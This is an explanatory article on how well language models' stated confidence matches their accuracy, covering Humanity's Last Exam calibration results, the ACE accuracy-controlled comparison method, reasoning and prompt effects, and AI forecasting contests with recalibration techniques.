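Models have become much more accurate on the exam. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. o3 had the lowest calibration error, at 34%. The current leader has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%. The second entry has 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%, and the third has 46.4% accuracy and an error of 51%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is fourth, with 46.1% accuracy and no listed calibration error. o3 has dropped to 20th place.

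The second and third entries are the most informative pair. Their accuracy is almost the same, so the 31-point difference in their calibration errors must come from their confidence scores. Comparing models whose accuracy differs more requires methods that control for accuracy.

The wider margin of error on the second entry's accuracy suggests that it is based on about 2,400 answers instead of 2,500. The missing answers cannot explain the difference in calibration error, because even if the model had answered 100 more questions wrong with 100% confidence, its calibration error would have risen only to about 28%.

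At these accuracies, random confidence would give an error of about 29%, or between 25% and 28% if the program leaves out the last group. The current leader, with an error of 39%, is still worse calibrated than that. Of the 53 entries with a calibration error, only the second-place entry is clearly better than its random baseline, and even that doesn't show that the model's confidence is higher when its answers are right.

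Calibration errors near 80% have become rare among the leading models, partly because accuracy has risen. Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same.

### New versions of the questions

On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a separate edition of the exam that it keeps updating. Over the past year, the organizers used internal checks and outside experts to correct questions, and they replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept private. The original 2,500 questions have not changed. Researchers are meant to switch to HLE-Rolling when models reach the limit set by errors in the original.

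For an overconfident model, correcting a faulty reference answer usually raises measured accuracy and lowers calibration error. Adding harder questions usually lowers accuracy and, unless the model also becomes less confident, raises calibration error. Calibration errors from HLE-Rolling and the original exam are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Another edition, HLE-Diamond, has its own ranking at Scale Labs, where Gemini 4 Argon was third with 53.2% in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists HLE-Diamond among the tests in the firm's model index and the original exam as a legacy evaluation.

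Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, measured how much correcting the exam can change models' results. They had experts check all 2,500 original questions, with models helping to find disagreements. They accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, with five runs per question.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
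|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40% | 46.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45% | 43.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55% | 38.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56% | 48.2% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56% | 36.4% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66% | 38.2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73% | 29.0% | 63% |

The revision lowered the calibration error by 7 to 10 points. Two of these models typically differ by about 13 points, so the choice of model affects the error somewhat more than the revision did. The ranking hardly changed, because the error fell by a similar amount for every model. For each model, the error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as expected if its stated confidence hardly changed.

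The effect was far larger on the questions where the revision changed the problem or the reference answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Part of this improvement is automatic, since a wrong reference answer causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Using models in the checks may also have favored corrections that agree with models' answers, although experts made the final decisions. The 689 uncertain questions could contain more faults. Even so, calibration errors of 32% to 63% remained after the revision, so faulty questions explain only a minority of the measured overconfidence.

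### One model, two calibration errors

Zhai and colleagues found an RMS error of 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original questions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared verbalized and sampled confidence in five commercial models, and found an ECE of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6's verbalized confidence on questions from the same exam. The difference is at least six points, although the RMS formula should have given the higher figure.

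Wang, Xiao and colleagues averaged the stated percentages over 50 replies and scored only the most common answer, while Zhai and colleagues used the exam's recommended prompt and five separate runs. The two groups may also have used different questions and allowed different amounts of reasoning, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one step.

Six points is small compared with the 33 points between the best and worst calibrated models in the table, but it is enough to reverse a close comparison. Zhai and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 better calibrated than GPT-5.2, with errors of 40% and 45%. Someone who compared their 45% for GPT-5.2 with the other paper's 46% for Claude would put GPT-5.2 ahead.

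## Comparing models that differ in accuracy: the ACE study

Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0 and 0.30, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, even when models are perfectly calibrated. A model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time.

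Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, measured how much this affects comparisons between models and proposed a method for removing the effect, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE). Their theoretical argument starts from two models, A and B, whose confidence values have the same distribution on right answers and the same distribution on wrong answers. The models differ only in their accuracies, $a_A$ and $a_B$. Let $\mu_1$ be the average confidence in right answers and $\mu_0$ the average in wrong ones. If both models are overconfident in every group of answers, then

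$$\mathrm{ECE}_A-\mathrm{ECE}_B=(a_B-a_A)(1-\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

For example, suppose two models both have an average confidence of 0.90 in their right answers and 0.80 in their wrong ones. The model with 40% accuracy has an ECE of 0.44, and the one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.17.

Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but the results follow the same pattern. Across 40 comparisons of two models on one benchmark, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

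### Three ways to match the models

ACE compares two models in three ways, which Yang and colleagues call views. The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on them. It then computes each model's ECE and Brier score on those questions. This view kept a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.

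The distribution-aligned view keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. If model A is the more accurate one, its answers get the weights

$$w_{\text{right}}=\frac{a_B}{a_A},\qquad w_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A},$$

which bring its weighted accuracy down to $a_B$. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B was right 72% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 41%. Each right answer from the larger model therefore counts as 0.58 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.07. The weights become large when a model makes few mistakes. With high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B got only 14 of 200 reasoning problems from the benchmark LiveBench wrong. Matching it to its 69% accuracy with low effort makes each of those 14 answers count 4.4 times.

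In the candidate-aligned view, each model rates both models' answers to each question. The models then judge the same answers, but the task changes because each model also rates answers it did not write. Kim and Kang's experiment with supplied answers showed that small models barely distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one that they did not write. If the ranking changes under this view, the cause may therefore be the new task rather than the removal of an accuracy difference. Yang and colleagues treat this view as a diagnostic and recommend the distribution-aligned one as the default.

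### How often the ranking changes

The study used nine open-weight models in eight pairs. Three pairs were a small and a large model from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). The other five were a single model in two settings, either with and without reasoning ("thinking") or at high and low reasoning effort. The questions came from TriviaQA, FreshQA (another set of factual questions), GPQA, LiveBench and the science and computing parts of MMLU-Pro.

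Yang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. For verbalized confidence and P(True), they showed the model its full response in a separate prompt. For sampled confidence, they drew ten replies and counted how many matched the first. Scoring the first reply instead of the most common one avoids the bias from selecting the reply with the most matches, although the first reply always counts as matching itself.

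The combinations of pair, benchmark, confidence source, metric and view gave 720 comparisons. In 265 of them (37%), the model that looked better calibrated before the adjustment looked worse after it. Yang and colleagues then resampled the questions 2,000 times, and 122 of these reversals, about one in six of all comparisons, held in at least 95% of the resamples. This is the most reliable figure. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies were less than ten percentage points apart, but they did not become steadily more common as the gap grew beyond ten points.

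The table shows how much lower the verbalized ECE was for the larger or thinking model. A negative number means the larger or thinking model had a higher ECE. For GPT-OSS, "thinking" means high instead of low effort.

| Comparison | Questions | Accuracy | Unadjusted | Distribution-aligned | Instance-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | TriviaQA | 41% to 72% | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
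| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | TriviaQA | 60% to 79% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | MMLU-Pro | 49% to 72% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | MMLU-Pro | 32% to 58% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | MMLU-Pro | 71% to 86% | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | MMLU-Pro | 77% to 89% | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, thinking | MMLU-Pro | 75% to 87% | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
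| GPT-OSS 120B, thinking | MMLU-Pro | 85% to 88% | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

After the adjustment, most of the advantage of larger models disappeared, except for Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro. Even that advantage depended on the source of confidence. With P(True), the two Llama models had nearly equal ECEs before the adjustment, and the 70-billion-parameter model was worse by 0.18 after it. The advantage of thinking disappeared in all four MMLU-Pro comparisons. On TriviaQA, thinking raised the verbalized ECE of three of these four models even before the adjustment.

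The table omits the GPT-OSS size comparison because its published results are unreliable. Its adjusted figures are identical to those from the comparison of reasoning efforts, which paired each model with itself, so they don't put the 20- and 120-billion-parameter models at the same accuracy. If the count of reversals uses the same figures, one eighth of the 720 comparisons are affected. The GPQA and LiveBench results also repeat some values across confidence sources, so TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, the two largest sets, are safer to rely on.

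### Should a less accurate model be less confident?

One objection to ACE is that a less accurate model should state lower confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time but states 90% confidence, its ECE of 0.30 is a real error. People who rely on the stated confidence will trust the model too much, even if 90% would be correct for another model.

ACE can penalize a model for being well calibrated. For example, one model might be right 90% of the time and always state 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30, while the second model's ECE stays at zero. The instance-aligned view favors the first model instead. If the first model is right wherever the second is, then out of 100 questions both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Accuracy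 on those 70 questions is 86%, so the first model's ECE is 0.04 and the second's is 0.26.

The size of the penalty in the distribution-aligned view is easy to calculate. Let a perfectly calibrated model have accuracy $a$, and let its average confidence be higher by $d$ on right answers than on wrong ones. Reweighting its answers to a lower accuracy $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{adjusted}}=(a-t)(1-d).$$

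Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 71% to 86% with thinking. If $d$ were 0.1, a perfectly calibrated model with those accuracies would have an adjusted ECE of 0.13. That is as large as thinking's whole advantage before the adjustment, so the reversal in the table is not evidence that thinking worsened the model's calibration. The adjustment penalizes even a perfectly calibrated model because the weights depend on whether an answer was right. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam has a similar effect.

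But how well a model judges its own answers is a separate question from how much it knows. If a larger model has learned more facts but is just as confident in its mistakes as the smaller one, its ECE falls although its self-assessment has not improved. Finding out whether size or reasoning improves self-assessment therefore requires separating it from knowledge.

The distinction is fair, but ACE is an awkward way to make it. When two overconfident models have the same accuracy, ECE is lower for the one with lower average confidence, whether or not its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC suits the question better because it depends only on how confidence is distributed over right answers and over wrong ones. Under the assumption in Yang and colleagues' argument, it therefore doesn't change with accuracy. Their results cover ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC.

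### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-weight reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions of the same models. Each model was prompted to solve the question, reason about its confidence and choose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. The results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical in every column, so one model's results were probably copied by mistake. Leaving out one of the two makes the count 27 of 30.

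Accuracy cannot explain all of this, because some of the reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts. These are the results for NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, where four of the six had lower accuracy:

| Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 to 0.491 | 0.297 to 0.195 | 0.720 to 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 to OR1-Preview | 0.517 to 0.470 | 0.297 to 0.219 | 0.720 to 0.759 |
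| GLM-4 to GLM-Z1 | 0.640 to 0.570 | 0.246 to 0.209 | 0.643 to 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 to EXAONE Deep | 0.511 to 0.452 | 0.302 to 0.288 | 0.721 to 0.743 |

The reasoning models had lower ECE despite lower accuracy, so their stated confidence must also have been lower. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was about 81% for Qwen2.5 and 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen. The reasoning models' higher AUROCs show that their confidence did not fall by the same amount on every answer.

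The three exceptions were all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest one. A model that lowers its confidence because its answer is missing is using real evidence, although Yoon and colleagues call the resulting advantage unearned.

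Two further experiments changed the reasoning but left accuracy nearly the same. In the first, GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while accuracy went from 72.7% to 73.1%. This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a one-sided argument for an answer would naturally raise confidence in it.

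The second experiment is more convincing. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompts of non-reasoning models. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as GLM-Z1's in the main comparison, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. An evaluator can therefore get much of the calibration benefit of a reasoning model by changing the prompt. GLM-4's starting ECE also depended on the setup, since it was 0.084 on TriviaQA in the main comparison.

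Yang and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues also found opposite effects of thinking on the same model, Qwen3-32B. On TriviaQA, thinking lowered the model's verbalized ECE from 0.21 to 0.06 in Yoon and colleagues' results but raised it from 0.25 to 0.29 in Yang and colleagues' results. None of these figures are adjusted for accuracy. (The 0.06 is in one of the duplicated rows, but Yoon and colleagues also describe a substantial improvement for Qwen3 in their text.) One likely cause is that the model gave its confidence during its reasoning in one study and in response to a separate prompt in the other. The studies also judged correctness differently. Yoon and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found 71% accuracy without thinking, while Yang and colleagues matched answers against a list of accepted names and found 54%.

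### Factual recall and expert questions

Mei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are well calibrated on knowledge retrieval and poorly calibrated on tasks that need expertise. They did not test non-reasoning models under the same conditions, so their results do not show whether reasoning improves calibration in either area.

The division between recall and expertise also fits their results poorly. Calibration was good on ARC-Challenge and MMLU but bad on both the graduate-level GPQA and SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Accuracy fits the results better. ECE rose as accuracy fell across the five question sets, with a correlation close to −1 for three of the four models and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mei and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated model would have a correlation near zero, because its confidence would fall along with its accuracy. By that standard, the high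 ECEs on hard questions are real calibration failures.

The ACE study also compared levels of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE went up, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers. These results do not contradict Yoon and colleagues, because increasing a model's reasoning effort is different from training it to reason. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue reasoning did not reliably improve its calibration.

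### Twelve models and four prompt styles

In *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues varied both the model and the prompt. They tested 12 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. They used four prompts: one requesting an answer and a probability, one requesting only a short answer, one requesting step-by-step reasoning, and one giving six solved examples. The table gives the ECE of token confidence for the five larger models on Natural Questions, the hardest set.

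| Model | Answer and probability | Answer only | Step by step | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.274 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.395 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.412 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.470 | 0.483 | 0.380 | 0.220 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.513 | 0.412 | 0.452 | 0.369 |

The choice of prompt affected ECE about as much as the choice of model. A model's ECE differed by an average of 0.18 between its best and worst prompts, and the best and worst models under the same prompt differed by an average of 0.19. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest ECE under every prompt, but Qwen2 72B ranked last with the answer-only prompt and second with solved examples. With verbalized confidence, however, Llama 3.1 70B ranked third.

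Solved examples generally raised accuracy more than the other prompts did, which also affects these comparisons. For all five models, token confidence was worse at ranking the answers with solved examples than with the answer-only prompt, even though ECE improved.

The study also provides evidence for the objection to ACE, because its results show that low accuracy doesn't force ECE to be high. Xia and colleagues trained a separate small language model to predict whether an answer was correct from the text of the question and answer. The ECE of its predictions stayed fairly stable as accuracy varied, while the ECEs of verbalized and token confidence rose when accuracy fell. For Gemma 2 27B on Natural Questions, one version of the predictor had an ECE of 0.038, compared with 0.512 for Gemma's verbalized confidence.

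That predictor was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same kind, from which it would have learned how often the models were right. It ranked the answers less well than Gemma's own verbalized confidence did, scoring 0.597 against 0.685 on the study's measure. Its general level of confidence was right, but it was worse at identifying which answers were wrong. The reply to the objection depends on the distinction between these two abilities.

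### Models with the same accuracy

Some differences between models can be checked without reweighting or discarding any answers, because a few models in Yang and colleagues' study happened to be about equally accurate. Three of them were right on 59.9% to 60.3% of the 1,500 TriviaQA questions. These are their unadjusted ECEs:

| Model | Verbalized | P(True) | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 0.250 | 0.312 | 0.128 |
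| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.338 | 0.347 | 0.074 |

Accuracy cannot explain these differences, so models differ in how well their confidence matches their knowledge. But a different model ranks first for each source of confidence. The best and worst models' ECEs differ by 0.09 to 0.12 within a column, while changing the source changes a single model's ECE by 0.11 to 0.27.

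Comparing the two GPT-OSS models gives a similar check on the effect of size. At high reasoning effort, the smaller model answered 86.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and the larger 88.2%, so accuracy could account for an ECE difference of only about 0.015. The larger model's verbalized ECE was 0.016 lower, leaving almost no advantage to attribute to size. With P(True), its ECE was 0.056 higher than the smaller model's, despite its higher accuracy.

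## Forecasting contests, where the choice of model often matters more

In forecasting, a model's answer is itself a probability, such as the chance that OpenAI will file to go public before March 15, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate confidence value. Events settle the outcome, which leaves a judge little room to change the result, though people still write the questions and rule on unclear cases. Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities for future events, runs contests for bots, which are programs that forecast with language models. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 contest, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

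Contests rank forecasters by Brier or log scores, which mix calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. About 33% of the yes-or-no questions in that contest resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who said 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22. A forecaster who said 95% for events that happened 85% of the time and 5% for events that happened 15% of the time would be less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but would have a better Brier score of 0.14.

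### A search through 100 prompts

In June 2025, Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, tested how much a better prompt could improve a model's forecasts. He used yes-or-no questions that were still open on the site, 112 to develop prompts and 230 to test them. Each search began with the control prompt from Metaculus' own bots. It asks for the time left, the status quo, a scenario for each outcome and a probability, and reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write 25 alternatives, then altered and combined the best ones until Wilson had tried 100.

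Because the questions were open, Wilson scored the forecasts against the probability $c$ given by the site's human forecasters. For a model's probability $p$, the score is

$$S=100\,\bigl[c(\log_2 p+1)+(1-c)(\log_2(1-p)+1)\bigr].$$

A forecast of 50% scores 0. Copying the crowd's forecast gets the maximum score, which averaged 38.8 on the test questions. The score measures how close a forecast is to the crowd's, so it can't show whether a model is calibrated, and it penalizes forecasts that are more accurate than the crowd's. The table gives the test scores with 90% intervals.

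| Model | Control prompt | Best prompt in development | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

An evaluator choosing a prompt before seeing the test results would have picked the one that did best in development. That prompt raised GPT-4.1 nano's score by 6.8 points and GPT-4.1's by 6.5, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 4.0. Switching from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 under the control prompt raised the score by 21.4 points. The second prompt happened to help GPT-4.1 nano far more than the development winner did, but still left it below GPT-4.1 with the control prompt.

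When models scored closer together, the prompt mattered about as much as the model. DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4.1 by 5.3 points under the control prompt. GPT-4.1 overtook it with an optimized prompt, though the intervals overlap. GPT-4.1's new prompts also helped o4-mini but hurt Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Many of the prompts Wilson tried were clearly worse than the control.

GPT-4.1's gain did not carry over to real outcomes in the fall 2025 contest. Over about 350 questions, it averaged 2.76 points per question with an optimized prompt and 4.71 with the standard one, according to a review of eleven analyses that Metaculus published in May 2026. The difference could be chance, because similar bots had margins of error of about 4 points in the next contest. But it would also be expected if the search had found prompts that led the model to imitate the crowd instead of predicting events.

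### Where the nine months come from

The review concludes that using a frontier model (one of the strongest available) matters most. It estimates that good scaffolding, the research tools and extra steps that developers build around a model, helps about as much as nine months of model progress. Both conclusions rest on peer scores, which compare the logarithm of a bot's forecast with those of its competitors, and where 0 is average.

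Much of the evidence for the first conclusion comes from bots that differ only in their model. At the end of 2024, Metaculus ran four such bots, whose average scores ranged from 6.6 for o1-preview to −9.9 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simple bots with strong models also did well against elaborate ones. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave o3 a single prompt came second out of 96.

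The nine-month figure is the lead of bots with scaffolding divided by the monthly rate at which models improve. In fall 2025, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, and the review's estimate is that models improve by about 0.9 points a month. This gives 6 to 12 months, with nine in the middle. The leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* provides a rough check on the monthly rate. It sets GPT-4o at 0 and gives GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort a score of 16.07. OpenAI released those models 18 months apart, so the gain was about 0.9 points a month.

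The measured gain from scaffolding is probably larger than a typical good developer would achieve, because choosing the top five after the contest favors bots that were lucky as well as good. In spring 2026, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide.

How much the choice of model matters also depends on who competes. Of the 39 developers who answered a survey after the fall contest, 34 used a frontier model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone has such a model. That is plausible, but it is partly because models of similar strength leave little room for the choice of model to affect results.

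Scaffolding has since become more valuable. The best single-prompt bot fell to 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus also compared 65 of its own bots that spring, nearly all with the same prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. That difference of 6.8 points is larger than the 5.4 points between first and twelfth place. Whether the model or the pipeline mattered more therefore depends on which of the two reasoning effort belongs to. (GPT-4.1 came seventh with an optimized prompt, but no GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt made the top twelve, so there is no direct comparison.)

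### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on 500 yes-or-no questions per round. Half come from data series such as inflation rates and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports results using a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4 scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would bring them level with superforecasters around November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

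GPT-4.5's score is hard to interpret because, on this version of the leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the current market forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and it repeated the exact figure on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated too, whether or not it can judge the evidence itself. On market questions, the measured rate of progress was 0.015 a year with the market forecast in the prompt and 0.036 without it.

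Metaculus' contests suggest that bots have since come closer to professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professionals by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The bots use scaffolding, so the improvement isn't due to models alone.

### Averaging, recalibrating and capping

Some steps change the score after the model has answered. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured several of them for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor then looks for disagreements, runs further searches and revises the average if it has high confidence in the change. The last step is a statistical correction. These are Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions:

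| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| o3 alone | 0.1221 |
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten agents | 0.1138 |
| Mean of ten, after correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |

Unlike sampled confidence, which counts how many replies agree, this method averages the probabilities themselves. The benefit follows from an identity. For $K$ forecasts $p_k$ with mean $\bar p$ and an outcome $y$,

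$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term is the spread of the forecasts, so the mean forecast always beats the average score of the individual forecasts by exactly that amount. Here the gain was 0.0042, which implies that the agents typically differed from their mean by 6 or 7 percentage points.

The supervisor lowered the Brier score to 0.1125 before correction. Simpler ways of using a language model to combine the forecasts scored 0.1168 and 0.1191, worse than the mean. The finished system's published score, 0.1076, is the same as the corrected mean's, so it's unclear how much the supervisor improves the final score.

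Alur and colleagues found that models hedge toward 50%, and they correct this with Platt scaling, which stretches the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d},\qquad d=\sqrt3.$$

This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. (General Platt scaling also has a term that moves all forecasts up or down.) The value of $d$ came from earlier work, not from fitting it to the test questions.

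Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the whole Brier score gain of 0.0064 must come from better calibration. The calibration part of the Brier score is the squared RMS calibration error, so the uncorrected forecasts had an RMS calibration error of at least $\sqrt{0.0064}=8\%$, apart from sampling error.

The same reasoning applies to Metaculus' bots from early 2025. Platt scaling improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, which implies an RMS calibration error of at least about 13%. ForecastBench's leading models improved by the same amount in a year, though on different questions.

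Recalibrating only one side's forecasts can reverse a ranking. In the May 2026 review, a forecasting system called 539 had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling lowered the system's score to 0.0934, so it appeared to beat the crowd, whose forecasts were not corrected. Alur and colleagues avoided this problem by also scaling the superforecasters' probabilities, and their system stayed ahead even with the value of $d$ that suited the superforecasters best.

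Stretching the odds moves forecasts away from 50%, so it helps only if they were too close to 50%. Moving a forecast from 60% to 67% improves the expected Brier score if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, and worsens it otherwise. Developers disagree about whether stretching works. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* analyzes a survey in which bots that pushed their forecasts toward the extremes in spring 2026 tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. But none of the survey's 33 correlations was significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

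Capping does the opposite at the ends of the scale by replacing any forecast beyond a limit with the limit. Its value depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a bot says 99.9% and a cap reduces this to 97%. Under a log score in Metaculus' units, the cap lowers the score by 3 points if the event happens and raises it by 340 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if such forecasts fail more than about once in 120 times, compared with about once in 65 under the Brier score. Leaving a single failure uncapped would lower a bot's average log score over 297 questions by 1.1 points, which is more than a month of model progress.

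Contests give mixed evidence on whether capping helps. Among prize winners in fall 2025, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the score, but across surveyed bots in spring 2026 the correlation was −0.03. That may be because a cap helps only when a bot makes an extreme mistake, such as misreading a question or treating an open one as already resolved.

All these corrections have small effects compared with access to current information. On 64 live markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

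### A story instead of a question

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found a prompt that did matter about as much as the model. Lu gave 12 models the same news summaries for 464 Metaculus questions. The direct prompt asked for a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the date the question resolves, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Some earlier work had suggested that fiction could draw out knowledge that direct questions miss. These are Brier scores for five of the models on the main set of 334 questions, using the median of five forecasts:

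| Model | Direct | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The narrative prompt made 11 of the 12 models worse. The average change was 0.04, which was also the typical difference between two models under the direct prompt. o3 dropped from first to fifth, but on the other 130 questions it lost only 0.017 and ranked first with the narrative prompt. Few evaluators would choose this prompt for a contest, so these results are better evidence of how much a strange prompt can hurt than of how much two sensible prompts would differ.

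Lu concludes that human experts are far ahead of o3, but the paper appears to compare the experts' median squared error across questions (0.0225) with o3's mean (0.1352). The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's, although they answered only 157 of the questions.

### The direction of the errors

Lu also plotted calibration separately from the Brier scores. With the direct prompt, the models were mostly overconfident when they gave high probabilities. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than predicted. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened half the time. Forecasts below 10% were fairly accurate.

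The narrative prompt reversed the error for the two Claude Sonnet models, which gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Platt scaling would barely help, because it leaves 50% unchanged unless it includes an intercept, which shifts all forecasts in the same direction. Under the direct prompt, the forecasts were overconfident, so moving them further from 50% would make calibration worse. Alur and colleagues' models instead gave forecasts that were too close to 50%, so a correction that suits one forecasting system can harm another.

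A more recent model also showed signs of hedging. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. In one example, the agent gave a 25% chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, in which over two million voted. It had estimated 1.34 million from the primary turnout but called the method unstable.

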